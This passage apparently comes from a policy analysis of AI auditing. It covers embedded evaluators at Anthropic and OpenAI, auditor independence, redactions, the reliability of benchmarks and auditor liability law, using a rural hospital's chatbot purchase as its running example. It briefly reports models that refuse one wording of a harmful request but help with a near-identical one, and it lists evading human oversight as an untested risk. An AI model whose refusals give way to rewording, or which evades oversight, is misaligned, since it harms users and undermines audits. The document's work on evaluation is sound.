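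Under the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.), by contrast, the developer finds its own evaluators. They must be independent and have expertise in the risk or in model testing, proper information security and a commitment to confidentiality. If a developer searches early and still finds nobody suitable, it may go ahead without independent evaluators, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

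Developers also choose their assessors in the voluntary arrangements that began in the United States in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had "employee-like access" to the company. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams, according to Сизов's Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

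Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee level" access. In November OpenAI named four assessors for a pilot: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

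| Arrangement | Who decides on access | What the company can remove | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts appointed by the European Commission | The Commission | The Commission must protect business secrets | The provider can object to an expert |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto over publication |
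| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI and Apollo agree the scope | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it another way |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff | OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

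Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication. A delay matters more for a buyer's decision than for a study of how models develop. If a warning about a chatbot appears three months late, a rural hospital may already have signed a contract for it.

The rule on employees' statements, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), could keep an important finding from being published. If an engineer told Apollo that a safety check had been skipped, and OpenAI would not confirm it, Apollo would need other proof before publishing. Apollo may still tell readers that OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in this way as essential to the agreement.

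How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A regulator concerned about such incidents needs an auditor inside the company. The rural hospital's auditor needs only the finished service, good questions and competent graders to find out how often a chatbot gives patients safe answers.

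### Whether an embedded auditor can be independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would normally have to step aside. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

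METR's financial independence is stronger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its main study there, although it used free access to the company's models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending heavily on any one client for revenue. Other professions often limit each client to 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that limit while there are so few leading AI companies.

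METR has also publicly contradicted Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic said in public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was worded with less certainty, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its figures. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This is some evidence that METR will criticise its host, but the correction was mild and did Anthropic little harm. A finding that threatened the release of a major model would be a harder test of METR's willingness to criticise.

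The EU's criteria could disqualify some of the people who know most about these companies. An assessor that has worked in a developer's offices, on its equipment and under contract to it has the kind of ties that the Commission must weigh. The Commission could still appoint such an assessor, perhaps to test a different company's model, but the provider would have obvious grounds to object.

Goodfire's role in the pilot is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider should not treat it as an independent audit.

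### Whether the test suits the purpose

Even an independent auditor with full access can run the wrong test. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that regulators should not rely on benchmarks at all, because scores don't show how a model will behave once people use it. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. A car that protects its passengers at 100 kilometres an hour should also protect them at 60, because engineers know how speed affects a crash. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a language model give a dangerous answer.

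One study tested how fragile safety scores are, using 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench, a set of safety tests based on regulations and company policies. The researchers wrote 20 versions of each request, changing only the formatting and the wording of the instructions around it, and gave them to 11 open models. Another model judged the 35,200 answers. For most models, the scores on the best and worst versions differed by at least 5 percentage points, and for Mixtral 8x7B by up to 20. Sometimes a model refused one version and gave detailed help with another that differed by a few characters.

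With only 160 requests per version, chance alone could produce a range of 5 points. But a typical model's scores differed significantly in 24 percent of pairs of versions, against about 5 percent expected by chance, so wording does affect scores. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and larger models' scores may vary less.

Stanovsky and colleagues compared test answers with other test answers and did not measure what happened after release, so their experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. An auditor can also reduce the problem by asking each question in several forms and reporting the worst result as well as the average. The rural hospital should ask whether the June auditor did this, since patients word their questions in many ways.

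Stanovsky and colleagues would have regulators divide uses into two tiers instead of relying on benchmarks. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would need audits of the system's actual output and oversight by a human expert. Lower-risk uses, such as summarising text, would need clear warnings to users. If advice about medicines fell into the high-risk tier, a pharmacist would have to supervise the chatbot, which would remove much of the saving that made the hospital want it.

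A battery can also miss the subject entirely. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well popular benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice:

1. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used.
2. They selected five of these benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.
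3. People labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers used the labels to check a language model's judgements.
4. The model then matched all the questions to the Code's list.

On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions were about a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2 percent were about unreliable performance. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. A company could score well on all six benchmarks without producing any evidence about those three risks.

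These figures cover six well-known public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests, and their final selection did not include the specialised biology tests that some of the companies reported, so the gap in what companies test is probably smaller. They conclude only that public benchmarks are insufficient "on their own".

A weak test can still be useful for rejecting bad systems. Suppose 60 of 200 medicines chatbots are unsafe, and a cheap test fails 60 percent of the unsafe ones and 5 percent of the safe ones. It would fail 36 unsafe chatbots and 7 safe ones, so about 84 percent of the chatbots that failed would be unsafe. Of the 157 that passed, 24 would be unsafe, or about 15 percent. That is about half the original rate, but still too high for a hospital to buy one without further checks. A regulator can likewise treat a poor score as a reason to investigate,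 and weigh a good score alongside other evidence.

Records from real use also have problems as a basis for decisions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars. California required companies to report how often their test cars handed control back to a person. The reports were never meant for ranking companies, which tested on different roads and in different conditions.

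An insurer could make the same mistake by comparing chatbots on their number of complaints. A chatbot with 30 complaints in 100,000 conversations has half the complaint rate of one with 12 in 20,000. Even these rates aren't comparable if one chatbot serves mostly healthy adults and the other serves patients who take ten medicines. Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators state their assumptions about such differences in an "evaluation contract" before they compare systems.

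### How long a result stays current

A certificate's usefulness depends more on what has changed since it was issued than on its age. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. An auditor might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine each new release as it comes out, and use automated tools to monitor a live service's behaviour continuously.

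They also recommend that a certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. Accountants have rough rules for how large an error must be to count as material, but there is no agreed rule for how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new audit. Until there is one, a buyer is safer if the certificate follows the sample contract and treats any change as material unless the auditor decides otherwise.

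At a minimum, an audit report should state when the auditor did the work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March, so readers can see that the report doesn't cover a model the company began using in April.

### Limits and redactions

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report state its scope, its assurance level, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The report should also list what the auditor left out and why, because "we ran out of time" and "the company refused access" mean different things to a buyer. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they recommend that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

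Redactions can leave a conclusion well supported or make it almost impossible to check. METR stated in its Frontier Risk Report that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. A reader who trusts METR can accept that the published evidence fairly represents the full evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tries to mark each place where a conclusion relies on non-public evidence.

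METR's study of how far AI has accelerated Anthropic's work is much harder to check. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. In November 2026 they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

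A committee of the British Parliament asked why material in the report had been redacted. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

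Members of the committee must now trust METR's judgement without seeing the basis for it, though Anthropic's reason may be good. They might trust it more if someone with no tie to either organisation had read the full version. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce partly addresses this problem, since the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings. But that committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, so it is a weaker check than a regulator would be.

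### Who answers for a careless audit

Courts have been deciding for almost a century when an outsider can sue an auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm certified a rubber importer's accounts and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. One lender, Ultramares, relied on the accounts and lost its money because the importer was insolvent.

New York's highest court held that Ultramares could not sue the accountants for mere carelessness. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still sue for fraud, and a jury could infer fraud if the audit was so careless that the accountants could not honestly have believed in it.

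Later American rules differ by state. Applied to the rural hospital, the main ones would work roughly like this:

| Rule | Who can sue for carelessness | The rural hospital's position |
|---|---|---|
| New York, since *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985) | Someone the auditor knew would rely on the report for a particular purpose, if the auditor also dealt with them in some way | Probably no claim unless the auditor had been in contact with it |
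| *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a summary of the law that many states follow | Members of a limited group that the auditor knew would receive the report for a particular kind of decision | A possible claim if the auditor knew the vendor would show the certificate to hospitals |
| New Jersey, under *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983) until its legislature narrowed the rule | Anyone the auditor could reasonably have expected to receive and rely on the report | Probably a claim |

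British law also limits who can hold an auditor liable. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who used its published accounts to decide whether to buy shares.

These cases concern accountants, and a court might treat AI auditors differently. Auditors can also try to limit their liability in the report itself. METR's warning about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would make it harder for a reader to argue that METR had invited them to rely on the evaluation. Transluce's published terms cover access, payment, staff, redactions and disputes, but not compensation for outsiders.

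Brundage and colleagues worry about too much liability as well as too little. An auditor is usually much smaller than the developer it examines, and one lawsuit could bankrupt it, so it might refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny is most useful. They recommend legal protection for auditors that act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as this doesn't leave an injured person with nobody to sue. They also want an accreditation scheme and an oversight body that could withdraw a bad auditor's credentials.

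In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress, which takes a looser approach. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. New auditors could therefore start work quickly, which could help while there are so few. But evaluators would have no licence to lose, so only their reputation, their contracts and the risk of a lawsuit would encourage them to take care.

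The rural hospital can seek protection by contract without waiting for the law. It can ask the auditor for a reliance letter, in which the auditor agrees that a named outsider may rely on the report, usually for a fee and with a cap on the auditor's liability. It can also ask the vendor to guarantee that the certificate is accurate and applies to the system delivered. If both refused, it would suggest that neither is confident enough in the result to pay for a mistake.

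### The rural hospital's decision

Suppose the auditor was independent, used well-chosen questions and will sign a reliance letter. The vendor says it has updated the chatbot twice since the audit, first replacing the underlying model and then changing the filters. The certificate therefore covers a system that the vendor no longer sells. If one in ten updates made a chatbot like this unacceptably unsafe, the chance that at least one of these two did so would be 19 percent (1 − 0.9²).

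The hospital could test the December version on 300 new questions. To be 95 percent confident that the chatbot is safe at least 90 percent of the time, it would need about 279 safe answers, or 93 percent. With that result, the hospital wouldn't need the June certificate. But a chatbot that really was safe 93 percent of the time would get 279 safe answers in only a little over half of such tests, so the hospital might reject a good product. With 1,000 questions, it would make that mistake far less often, but the grading would cost more.

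The June result can still help the hospital decide which chatbots are worth that expense. If three vendors want the contract and only one has passed an independent test, the hospital should probably test that one first. It could share the cost with other hospitals that are considering the same version, and ask the vendor for a contract clause that requires retesting after updates. If it needs the service before the results are ready, a pharmacist can check each answer before the patient sees it.
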